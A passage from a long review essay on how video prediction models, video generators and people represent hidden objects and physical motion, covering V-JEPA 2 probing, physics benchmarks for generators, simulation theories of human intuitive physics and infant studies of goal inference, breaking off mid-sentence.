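Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an NVIDIA model that predicts the next piece of a video from the earlier ones, had a similar weakness. In 97% of scenes where the ball had spent about a second in a stationary box, Cosmos gave the ball's reappearance a higher probability than it did in the exit control. When the box moved, this fell to 53%, about what a model with no memory of the contents would get. This suggests that keys left under a napkin are easier to keep track of than keys in a bag that somebody carries out of the room.

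All these scenes came from one simple renderer. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that takes robot actions into account for planning, so a robot built on it might do better or worse.

### Filling in from the surroundings

V-JEPA 2's pretraining used tube masking, which hides the same blocks in every frame, and hid about 90% of the picture. It never included a region that disappears partway through an otherwise visible video. To see whether the unfamiliar masking caused the failure, Xie and Alanwar hid a block in every frame and let the ball approach it in full view for 2.1 seconds. One step after the ball entered the block, the huge model represented it as present in 52% of scenes, the giant model in 33% and the large model in 8%. None exceeded 30% after that. When they also hid 90% of the surroundings, the huge model continued to represent the ball as present for 1.1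 seconds, in at least 87% of scenes. The other two still stopped doing so within 0.3 seconds.

This is probably because the predictor fills a hidden patch from whatever surrounds it at the same instant, and uses earlier frames only when little of the current one is visible. Another test fits this explanation. When the ball came back into view in the last four frames, the prediction changed only for the step just before its return, from 0% to 15%. A model that connected the ball's appearances before and after it was hidden would also have placed it in the steps between them.

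Xie and Alanwar treat this as a hypothesis, and one of their results complicates it. They trained the large model for 16,000 more steps on ordinary video, still with tube masks, and it then kept a representation of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Their training differed from Meta's in several ways, and they don't know which difference was responsible. When they added masks that hide a region only from some moment onward, the model instead represented the hidden object as staying where it was last visible, even if it had been moving. So training on video prediction can lead a model to keep representing hidden objects, but how it represents them depends on training details that have no obvious connection to objects.

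### When the score rises without the belief

Teaching a model directly to predict the hidden object took very little training. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on synthetic videos in which a ball goes into a box that later opens. Before this training, the huge model predicted the ball in the box in at most 17% of scenes. Afterward, it predicted the ball in 100% of scenes at every delay up to 2.93 seconds, and in at most 2% of the controls. A high score was likely because the training and test videos came from the same renderer. With backgrounds from natural video, the score was between 85% and 97%.

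The new expectation also persisted despite contrary evidence. In a version of the hidden-band test where the final frames showed that the ball was gone, the trained predictor kept placing a ball in the band for 1.6 seconds in at least 65% of scenes. A person who lifts the napkin and finds no keys revises their view of where the keys were a moment earlier, but the model did not revise its predictions in this way.

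The same 3,000 steps raised the huge model's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether this gain came from learning about containment, Xie and Alanwar trained other copies on similar videos without the container lessons. In one set the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random place in every frame. They scored each model on IntPhys in two ways, by giving it two frames of context and by taking its lowest surprise over several context lengths.

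| Training of the huge model | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Expects a moving ball after 1.07 s | Expects a ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | At most 17% |
| Containers | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 100% |
| Moving objects | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | At most 30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | At most 30% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | At most 30% |

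Training without containers raised the score at least as much, though the model still lost track of a ball in a box. Training on scenes where nothing moved gave 93.8% with two frames, though that model usually lost track of a moving ball within about a second. Training on the videos in which no object persisted from one frame to the next also helped, so part of the gain probably came from adapting to plain computer-generated scenes. Some of the gain may also have come from the noise at the hidden cuts, since these scores are for the original IntPhys. The container training made no difference on IntPhys 2.

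The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In videos of real hands closing over a coin, the encoder mostly failed to retain information about the coin. When Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, it learned a shortcut, predicting a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin had visibly been removed before the hand closed. When they also trained the encoder, with examples of removed coins, the model correctly distinguished hands that still held the coin from hands that didn't on all eight held-out clips from one collection, but its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, far below chance.

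A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a particular belief, even when the benchmark's designers meant to test for that belief. The two-world test has a similar limit. Training on randomly jumping objects also improved its results, so a model can do better on the test by becoming familiar with the renderer, without learning that objects persist.

### Where the error falls

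A total score can also be correct because of errors in the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible video departs from its possible twin. They compared the usual score, an average over all the predicted patches, with one that covers only the marked patches. In one pair the overall score was slightly positive (0.0007), which counts as a correct answer, while the score at the violation was clearly negative (−0.0318). The model had predicted the impossible event more accurately than the possible one, but errors in the background hid this in the overall score.

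Of 150 pairs from a test set called Physical Concepts, the two scores gave different verdicts on 43 (28.7%). Only the local score was right on 24 of these, and only the overall score on 19. Both were right on 47 pairs and both wrong on 60. These results come from one early checkpoint of a small V-JEPA model that was below 50% accuracy on either score, so this rate of disagreement does not apply to stronger models. By the end of that model's training, the rate was about 11%, though accuracy was still close to chance.

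The choice of score can still change the conclusion about a model. Another small V-JEPA model got about 80% of the continuity pairs right when scored overall but only 54% when scored at the place of the violation, so its apparent grasp of continuity was mostly a response to something else in the video. A larger model got 68% right overall and 73% at the place of the violation.

### Reading the layers

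Researchers use probes to look for physical information inside the network instead of in its errors. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each layer of several video encoders to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, and declined toward the output. In simple videos of a rolling ball, probes could detect the ball's speed from the earliest layers but its direction only from about a third of the way through.

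A physics engine, which simulates objects in a video game, would calculate the ball's direction once and use it again to judge whether its path was possible. Joseph and colleagues found no sign of this reuse. The features that carried direction overlapped with those that separated possible from impossible videos about as little as random features would. Direction was also spread over many features. Changing one of them left the probe's reading more than 80 degrees from the target direction, while changing dozens together brought it within half a degree.

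They also blocked the attention heads in those layers, the components that move information between patches, from combining nearby patches and frames. In one version, accuracy on possible and impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at recognising still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. So that part of the encoder does build the information. But these interventions measured the effect on another probe, not on V-JEPA 2's prediction of the hidden patches, so they don't show whether the predictor uses what the encoder builds.

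Another weakness of their IntPhys result is that a probe trained on the original videos could learn to spot the change in noise at each cut. They found that the ability to detect shuffled frames appears at the same depth, which would fit a general sensitivity to breaks in a video. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports a flatter pattern on IntPhys, with 69.8% accuracy at the first layer and a peak of only 70.1%. A signal that a probe can read at the first layer may well be something simpler than physics. The findings about speed and direction don't depend on IntPhys.

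*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* avoids the problem by using IntPhys 2, and compares V-JEPA, VideoMAE (which predicts pixels) and a video generator, LTX-Video. A probe succeeded on a scene if it ranked both possible videos above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. The best result was 73.9% for VideoMAE, compared with 66.0% for V-JEPA 2 and about 50% for LTX-Video. The order of the first two is unreliable because the test set had only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's result varied widely between training runs. In all three families, the information the probes used was weakest in the early layers.

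These figures look much better than V-JEPA 2's surprise score on IntPhys 2, which is close to chance, but each probe had been trained on 151 labelled scenes to recognise impossible videos in this benchmark. Scores also depended heavily on the type of probe. On Minimal Video Pairs, a linear probe of V-JEPA scored 47.5%, while a small network that could compare patches over time scored 95.0%. Some of that gain may come from the stronger probe's own computation. Retraining the stronger probes with random labels brought them down to roughly chance, which rules out simple memorisation but not this possibility.

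Shuffling the frames lowered V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys 2 from 78.4% to 54.9% in one run, but V-JEPA 2.1's score stayed at 60.8%. Whether a ball has vanished behind a screen depends on the order of events, so the V-JEPA 2.1 probe must have been using information that doesn't depend on order.

The result of Xie and Alanwar's box test depended on the choice of probe. A probe trained on the encoder's features found almost no balls in the predictor's output, but a new probe trained on that output could tell scenes with a ball in the box from the controls at least 99% of the time. Some effect of the ball had reached the output, but not in the form the encoder uses to represent a ball. A planning system that expected ordinary encoder features would treat the box as empty.

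### Video from infants' own cameras

Training a model on video from young children's viewpoints did not fix these failures in one study. It might have helped, because internet video is full of edits and camera cuts, while an infant sees the same few rooms and objects from one moving viewpoint. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than 1.7 million hours of video, and 54% for a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos.

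Every model was near chance, so we can't tell from the comparison which kind of video is better. Neither infants' video nor a vast amount of other video was enough to lift this architecture well above chance on this test. Xu and Cai's small model learned from BabyView, a newer collection of about 868 hours, and scored near 50% on Physical Concepts and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. The V-JEPA models that did better were several times larger and had seen over a hundred times as many clips, so again we can't isolate the effect of the video's source.

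Su and colleagues suggest that what the model lacks is information about action. A child who turns her head or pushes a cup knows what movement she made and sees what follows, whereas a model trained on video from her camera only has the images. They propose training on video that comes with a record of movement and actions. They also note that SAYCam is a small sample of what a child sees, so more of the same video might also help.

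The evidence from infants supports only part of the suggestion. Infants react to some violations when they have hardly begun to grasp things, so their first expectations can't come from handling objects, though they could come from moving their eyes and heads. Xie and Alanwar also taught V-JEPA 2 to retain information about a moving ball for over a second by training it further on video alone. This suggests that some of the deficit comes from how the model learns rather than from what the videos lack.

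### Models with objects built in

Other researchers have built persistence into the model. *Modeling expectation violation in intuitive physics with coarse probabilistic object representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes ADEPT, in which a neural network picks out the objects in each frame and records their rough shape, position and movement. A second part keeps many guesses about the scene. It moves each guess forward with a physics simulator, adds some randomness, and drops the guesses that fit the next frame badly, a method known as particle filtering. When a cube goes behind a screen, the simulator keeps it in the guesses, so an empty space behind the lifted screen contradicts them. ADEPT beat standard networks at recognising impossible scenes and often matched people.

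PLATO, the model in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022), has objects built in but must learn the physics. It has eight slots, each holding a code for one object, along with a record of earlier codes and a separate memory for each object. From these it predicts every object's next code, accounting for how the objects affect each other. PLATO reacted to violations of all five principles (continuity, persistence, solidity, unchangeableness and directional inertia) in Physical Concepts, the test set that Piloto and colleagues made for it. It needed the equivalent of only 28 hours of visual experience. Matched networks with a single code for the whole scene did no better than chance, even when they had more capacity.

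That comparison is good evidence that dividing a scene into objects makes physics much easier to learn. But PLATO's dataset labeled which pixels belonged to which object and which object in one frame was the same as in the next. When a ball came out from behind a pillar, the labels already identified it as the ball that had gone in. Making that identification is a good part of what a robot has to do to keep track of a set of keys. The four V-JEPA models that Xu and Cai tested had no such labels, and all of them scored below 50% on directional inertia. They had also never trained on this kind of animation, while PLATO had learned from thousands of similar scenes.

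ADEPT depends on its designers in a different way, since it can simulate only the kinds of event they wrote into it. Hayes's plan to write down everyday physics had the same problem. Many things at a dinner table, such as a folded napkin or a spilled drink, have physics that is hard to write down.

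## Predicting how things will move

ADEPT keeps many slightly different guesses about a hidden cube, and according to one theory, people do something similar. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people use an "intuitive physics engine" in the mind to judge, for example, roughly what will happen to a glass near the edge of a table if the table is knocked.

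### Noisy simulation

People see a scene imprecisely, so the proposed engine starts from a sample in which each object is shifted slightly from its true position. It adds a small random push to allow for a draught or a bump, then simulates the scene in short time steps, using approximate rules for gravity, friction and collisions. It repeats this several times, each time from a new sample, and averages the outcomes.

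Take a tower of ten blocks and ten runs. In three runs nothing falls. In the other seven, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9 blocks fall. The tower therefore comes down in 70% of runs. The figure that Battaglia and colleagues compare with people's ratings is slightly different, because it is the average share of blocks that fall:

(0 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9) / (10 × 10) = 0.45.

Suppose the real tower is barely balanced. A simulation from the exact positions would give 0 because nothing falls. The noisy simulation gives 0.45 because most towers that look almost the same would collapse.

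To test the idea, Battaglia and colleagues asked 13 people to rate 60 such towers, six times each, from 1 to 7 on whether they would fall. The model fitted these ratings best when its noise combined an error of 20% of a block's shorter side with a push about as strong as a light tap. With these settings, its output had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for exact physics. People's accuracy was 66%. One delicately balanced tower stood, but people rated it among the least stable, as the noisy model predicted.

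The later experiments are better evidence, because a model with adjustable noise might fit one task by luck. With the same settings, the model's predicted direction of fall was within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of towers. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, a version that accounted for weight correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings, against 0.63 for a version that ignored it. In the last experiment, people imagined a bump to a table of red and yellow blocks and judged which colour would mostly fall off. The model's correlation with their judgements was 0.89, with only the strength of the push changed. Each experiment had just 10 to 13 participants, and the correlations are with their average answers, so they don't show how any one person reached an answer.

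The spread of people's answers suggested that each judgement used only about three to seven runs. Even so few runs can be enough to identify the more likely outcome. If a tower falls in 70% of possible runs, there is about an 84% chance that it will fall in at least three out of five.

### Evidence against simulation

Adults make mistakes about simple motion. A ball that rolls out of a curved tube travels in a straight line, but *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* reports that people often expect an object on a curved path to keep curving. Many people also believe that a ball dropped by someone walking falls straight down, but it keeps the walker's forward speed. People who predicted motion by running a physics simulation in their heads, even a noisy one, should not make either mistake.

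Defenders of simulation explain the curved-path errors in two ways. *Invariant representations* attributes them to the demands of the experiments, or to expectations that work well in ordinary life, and Battaglia and colleagues point out that most participants in the early studies answered correctly. The errors may also arise because people are explaining motion rather than predicting it. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* observes that people stack dishes in elaborate arrangements on a drying rack but have trouble explaining how gravity works in basic situations. If so, simulation guides the stacking and something else produces the explanation. The theory would then cover only some physical judgements, and its supporters would have to say which.

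Errors in judging probability are harder to explain away. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed people videos of physical events and asked how likely one event was to happen, or how likely two events were to both happen. The probability of both can't exceed the probability of either one, but the 60 participants in the first experiment consistently rated the pair as more likely. A further experiment with 180 people extended the result.

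Averaging over simulations should not produce this error. If a ball hits a block in seven of ten runs, it can hit the block and knock it over in at most seven. Someone who ran a few new simulations for each question would sometimes get a higher probability for both events together than for the hit alone, but only by chance and not consistently. However, the original scenes involved only two objects in a very regular setting, and *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new kinds of scene but not in others.

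Balaban and Ullman's *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) reports another difficulty: people seem to struggle to imagine two objects moving at once. Participants watched an animated ball bounce and vanish, then imagined the rest of its motion and estimated when it would hit the ground. They did this well for one ball. With two balls that bounced at different rhythms, their answers fitted a model that moves one ball at a time better than a model that moves both together. The study included nine experiments with 313 people in all. Making the two balls move as a group reduced the problem but did not remove it. According to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), people did much better when both balls stayed visible, and offering them money made no apparent difference.

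If people can move only one imagined object at a time, it is unclear how they could simulate ten falling blocks several times in the moment it takes to judge a tower. Ullman still favours the simulation theory and is looking for the shortcuts that make it workable. Bass (2022) proposes one, partial simulation, in which people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant. For a tower, this might mean the two or three blocks that overhang the most.

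Partial simulation could also explain the probability errors. People might simulate the block when asked about the ball and the block, but leave it out when asked about the ball alone. The two answers would then come from different simulations and could be inconsistent. But the theory can fit many results if researchers decide afterward which objects count as relevant, so it needs an independent rule for what people leave out.

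In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues set out three commitments that any simulation theory has to make and argue that these make the theory itself less plausible. The alternative is that people use learned rules of thumb. Battaglia and colleagues tested a version in which people judge a tower from features such as its height and the positions of its blocks. This version predicted people's ratings less well than simulation did, but the study covered only the features the researchers had thought of. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites later experiments that favour a "good-enough" but inflexible mapping from what people see to what they do, and describes the debate as open.

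### Which human standard to use

Whether or not people simulate, their successes and mistakes help show what we should want from a model. We have no reason to want it to copy human mistakes about curved tubes, but exact physics is not always the right target either. An exact simulator would predict that the delicately balanced tower will stand, whereas people call it unsafe, which is the more useful answer for someone about to walk past it with a tray.

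A reasonable standard for a model is what people can do in ordinary scenes. They can roughly predict the next few seconds, even when positions and pushes vary a little. Where people do badly, as with two unseen balls, researchers should compare the model with physics instead. Tests of video generators mix these standards, and some of the failures they report would not bother a person.

### Continuing a real video

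The Physics-IQ benchmark compares a video model's continuation of an event with a recording of what happened. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 events twice from each of three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. The events include a heavy weight dropped on a pillow and a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip if it accepts a single image, and generates the next five seconds.

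The score combines four measurements: where movement happens, where and when it happens, how much happens in each place, and how far the pixels differ. Real events vary a little even when repeated carefully, so Motamed and colleagues set 100 as the score that a recording of an event gets when compared with a recording of its repeat. The best of eight early generators, VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0. In a separate test, people saw a real clip beside a generated one and chose the generated clip as more plausible in only 3 of 200 trials.

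Despite Sora's low physics score, its videos were the hardest for Gemini 1.5 Pro to tell from real ones. Motamed and colleagues found no significant relation between how realistic a model's videos looked and its physics score, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Sora scored low partly because it often cut to a new camera angle against instructions, which has little to do with physics. The measurements can also be too lenient. Stable Video Diffusion often invented objects and moved them implausibly, but it did about as well as several other models on the measure of where movement happened.

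Newer generators score higher. *GEOPHYS* reports 50.0 for MAGI-1, a 24-billion-parameter generator that continues a video. These scores are not percentages of events predicted correctly. A physically possible continuation loses points if the ball rolls left in the recording but right in the generated video.

Human ratings avoid that problem because raters can accept any plausible outcome. In *VideoPhy2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each of 200 everyday actions, such as playing tennis, into a prompt for a video generator. People rated the resulting videos from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the prompt and, separately, for physical common sense. A video passed only if it scored at least 4 on both, so a generator could not succeed with a plausible video of the wrong action. Wan2.1-14B, an openly available model, had the highest pass rate. People also judged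 whether each video obeyed specific physical rules, and they most often found violations of conservation laws, such as conservation of momentum.

### How fast things fall

A developer can't tell from a rating of 3 out of 5 what went wrong. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measured physical quantities directly from generated videos. To measure gravity, they placed a checkerboard of known size behind a falling object, tracked the object, fitted a curve to its height over time, and read off its acceleration. On their own recordings, the method gave 9.78 metres per second squared for a straight drop, close to the true 9.81.

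The next table gives the average results, and the spread between videos, for straight drops when the opening came from a computer-rendered scene. The last column converts each average into the time a glass would take to fall from a table 75 centimetres high.

| Source of the video | Acceleration (m/s²) | Time for the glass to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Real gravity | 9.81 | 0.39 s |
| Cosmos-2.5 (2B) | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 0.38 s |
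| Kling 3.0 | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 0.51 s |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 1.10 s |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 1.14 s |

NVIDIA's Cosmos-2.5 was close on average, but its individual videos varied widely, even for the same object on the same path. A person would probably not notice a glass that took half a second to fall, but would notice one that took over a second.

The comparison is unfair to some models, however. Cosmos received a short video with the fall already under way, while Kling, Runway and Wan started from a single image, which contains no information about speed. A low figure can also mean slow motion rather than weak gravity. A real fall played at about a third of normal speed would give the same reading as Runway's average. Slow motion is common in online videos, so a generator may well have learned it from them.

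Playback speed does not explain the results for thick liquids as easily. In these tests, a steel ball sinks through glycerine, corn syrup or honey, and it sinks more slowly in a thicker liquid. On real recordings, the method found honey to be about 11 times as viscous as glycerine. Upadhyay and colleagues then measured how often a generator made the ball sink more slowly in the thicker of two liquids, and most comparisons were near chance. The generators were better at friction, and most made a block slide less easily on rubber than on plastic. They tended to make unusual materials behave like average ones.

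*WorldBench* also compares the outlines of objects in a generated video with their true outlines, frame by frame. The first Cosmos diffusion model had an average overlap of 0.45 over 33 frames and 0.26 over 121. Small errors grow as a prediction gets longer, as they would for people, which is another reason to judge models mainly on their predictions for the next few seconds.

### Two objects in one scene

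Slow motion affects everything in a scene equally, so comparing two objects within the same video removes the problem. If two balls fall from different heights, for example, the ratio of the heights should equal the square of the ratio of the times, whatever the playback speed or the size of the picture. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this idea in *Principia*. They recorded 401 scenes covering eight phenomena and edited some of the images to make 529. They gave each generator the first frame and a text prompt.

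For six of the phenomena, the score compares two quantities, *a* and *b*, that should be equal:

*S* = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (|*a*| + |*b*|).

For instance, two blocks of different mass should slide down matching ramps in the same time. If one takes 1.0 seconds and the other 1.5, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. For thrown balls and for collisions, the score is the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther.

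| Generator | Sliding blocks | Rolling cylinders | Falling balls | Stretched springs | Collisions | All eight phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
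| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, so visual quality is again a poor guide to physical accuracy. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also conclude that larger networks are no better at physics, but their results only partly support this. The larger Wan model scored twice as high overall as the smaller one, and the larger Cosmos model also beat its smaller version, though both larger models did worse on some phenomena.

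The best results are less impressive than they look, because a generator that ignored mass and moved both blocks identically would score a perfect 1.0 on the sliding test. A hollow cylinder rolls only about 15% more slowly than a solid one of the same mass and radius, so giving both cylinders the same motion would still score at least 0.93. The falling-ball test requires the generator to treat the two objects differently in the right proportion, and Gemini Omni's score dropped to 0.30 on that test.

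The worst results, too, probably reflect more than failures of physics. Guessing which of two objects goes farther should be right half the time, but no generator scored above 0.07 on collisions. Either the generators consistently sent the wrong block farther or, more likely, many videos contained no proper collision to measure. Thozhiyoor and colleagues filtered out videos whose motion wasn't basically correct, but they say they do not automatically separate missing or deformed objects from violations of physics.

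Human common sense is not enough to pass all of these tests. Many adults expect a heavier block to slide down faster, and few could say how a pendulum's length affects its swing. A generator that fails on sliding blocks may still predict well enough whether a plate will slide off a tilted tray, but one that cannot produce a collision at all falls well short of human common sense.

### Knowledge that the videos do not show

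A video generator might model physics more accurately than a single one of its videos shows. The probes in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* offer modest support for this. LikePhys, a 2025 benchmark, instead shows a generator two matched videos, one of them physically impossible, and checks which one the generator treats as more likely. The generator doesn't have to make a video, so a model that represents gravity correctly but renders it badly could still pass.

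*GEOPHYS* reports average scores of 39% to 56% for twelve generators on 650 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Scores varied widely by type of scene. Wan2.1-14B was right on 87% of pendulum pairs and 85% of pairs involving fluids, but on only 36% of pairs showing rivers. Several older generators scored 16% or 17% on flags, which means they reliably preferred the impossible flag. Something other than physics, perhaps the amount of movement, must explain scores so far below chance, and it could also explain the good scores.

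*GEOPHYS* is a method for spotting impossible videos with networks trained only on still images. The network turns each frame into a list of features, and the method measures how smoothly those features change over time. A ball that vanishes causes a sudden jump in the features. Four such networks, each used alone, picked out the impossible video in 78% to 81% of LikePhys pairs and 59% to 62% of IntPhys 2 pairs.

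The headline figures of 98.3% and 93.3% come from combining the four networks, and the second is hard to believe. Four independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would reach only about 65% by majority vote. At least one of them would be right about 97% of the time, so 93.3% looks more like the share of pairs that at least one network got right than the accuracy of a rule that has to choose one answer for each pair. The single-network figures are safer to rely on. The method also gives the same result when a video runs backwards, so it could not distinguish a glass shattering from one reassembling itself.

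The experiment with MAGI-1 gives the most useful evidence about generators. MAGI-1 produced 16 continuations for each Physics-IQ scene, and *GEOPHYS* chose one without seeing the real outcome. This raised the score from 50.0 to 64.5, and always choosing the highest-scoring continuation would have given 72.9. MAGI-1 can therefore produce much better predictions than it usually does. Some of the gain may come from choosing videos with less movement, because movement fell as the Physics-IQ score rose. But if the rest is real, part of the problem is selecting among a generator's predictions, which is easier to fix than missing knowledge.

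### What text supplies

Language models instead learn physics from text. People have written that honey is thicker than glycerine and that heavy and light blocks slide down a ramp at the same rate, and a language model can repeat and explain both facts. Bansal and colleagues relied on this ability when they built their benchmark by having a video-language model propose the rules each video should obey, such as that a tennis ball travels through the air in an arc.

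A model that can state the right physical rule may still not recognise when a video breaks it. Bansal and colleagues asked people whether videos broke such rules, then trained a video-language model on some of their answers. The trained model judged the videos better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model of the time.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested the same step with four vision-language models. They showed each model real scenes along with simulated ones, some of which broke the law being tested, and asked it to answer pass or fail. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, and two Qwen models 54% and 50%. These models are older than Gemini 4 Argon, which does much better on IntPhys 2, so current models might score higher on this test too.

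Both Gemini models judged only stretched springs well, scoring 90% and 84%. A spring's final length is visible in a single frame, whereas most of the other tests depend on timing. On rolling cylinders, where the difference in time is small, the models scored 47% and 52%. They more likely failed to extract accurate times from the video, which they would need to apply even a correct law, than failed to learn the laws themselves. It seems unlikely that they learned the law for springs but not the one for falling objects, which is at least as familiar.

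Everyday predictions also need numbers that no text contains. Many texts explain that a tablecloth pulled away fast enough leaves the glasses standing. Whether a particular pull is fast enough depends on the friction between the glass and the cloth, *μ*, and on how long the cloth takes to slip out, *t*. While the cloth slides beneath it, the glass moves about ½*μgt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *μ* = 0.3, a 0.1-second pull moves the glass about 1.5 centimetres, and a 0.5-second pull moves it about 37 centimetres. A language model can supply the formula and do the arithmetic, but *μ* and *t* have to come from looking at the cloth and the hand pulling it.

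## Reading goals and costs from actions

What a person does depends on what they want and how much effort they will make to get it, and people can judge both from very little evidence. If a guest gets up during dinner and walks around the table to move a half-written letter away from the wine, anyone watching can tell that the letter matters to the guest. If the letter had been next to the guest's own plate, moving it would be much weaker evidence, because it would take so little effort.

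### What infants expect of a reaching hand

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward in which infants of 5 and 9 months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and never for a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy rather than the same place.

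The familiarity objection to the rotating-screen experiment applies here too, but a 2007 study by Buresh and Woodward weakens it. Infants of 9 and 13 months looked longer when an actor reached for a toy that the same actor had passed over, but not when a new actor reached for it. A preference for familiar movements should not depend much on who makes them, although a new face could also have distracted the infants.

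Infants also expect agents to avoid unnecessary effort. In 1995 Gergely, Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a big circle. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants were surprised if the small circle still jumped, even though they had watched it jump many times. Infants who see an agent move inefficiently from the start form no expectation about its path. Gergely and Csibra proposed that infants interpret an action as an efficient way to reach a goal, given the obstacles. The same reasoning can be used to infer an obstacle from an action. In a 2003 experiment, one-year-olds who saw an agent take a detour behind a screen expected the screen to be hiding an obstacle.

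Liu and colleagues (2017) tested whether ten-month-olds use effort to judge how much an agent values a goal. The infants saw an agent that would overcome a harder obstacle to reach one object than to reach another. When both objects were then available, the infants looked longer if the agent chose the one it had made less effort to reach. To find this choice odd, they had to compare how much the agent wanted each object, using only what it had been willing to do to get them.

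Most of these studies tested one expectation at a time, with different displays. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) instead tested 11-month-olds on six tasks with the same kind of animation, in which simple shapes without eyes or limbs move around a maze seen from above. In the larger of two experiments, with 47 to 49 infants per task, the infants looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object for a new one (*p* = 0.049) and when it took a needless detour (*p* = 0.008). A smaller first experiment had found both effects. But the infants did not reliably treat a preference as belonging to one agent, or recognize that an agent might choose a new object when its usual one had become unreachable. Earlier studies with live actors had found signs of similar abilities, so the simple animations may have been too hard to interpret.

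### Whether infants prefer helpers

A stronger claim is that infants judge agents by how they treat others. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who watched a character struggle up a hill preferred a character that helped it to one that hindered it. In a 2011 version, one puppet helped another open a box and a third got in the way, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. That figure comes from *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015), which describes two attempts to replicate the result. Many psychologists took such findings as evidence that moral judgement begins before speech.

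Several attempts to repeat the findings failed. Hamlin gave Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone detailed advice on the procedure for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but only half of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, then ran a much larger replication of the hill experiment, reported in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. The analysis included 567 infants aged roughly 5 to 10 months from 37 laboratories, and just under half preferred the helper. The consortium concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

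This result undermines the claim that infants in their first year prefer helpers, at least in the hill experiment, but it has little effect on the evidence that infants recognize goals. An infant could understand that the climber wants to reach the top without preferring either of the other two characters. Reaching for a puppet may also be a poor measure of preference. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants did look more at helpers in a scenario involving a ball. Earlier studies may have found a larger effect for that scenario than for the hill.

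The failed replications still justify caution about the other infant studies, many of which tested small samples in a single laboratory. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of ManyBabies' first decade, reports that some findings replicate well and others do not. The finding that infants expect efficient action is among the more reliable, because researchers have obtained it with people, puppets and geometric shapes as the actors.

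### The naive utility calculus

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) combined these expectations into one theory, the naive utility calculus. It is called naive because it describes how ordinary people interpret each other's choices, whether or not people really choose this way. An observer assumes that the utility of an action *a* is the reward from the goal it reaches minus the cost of getting there:

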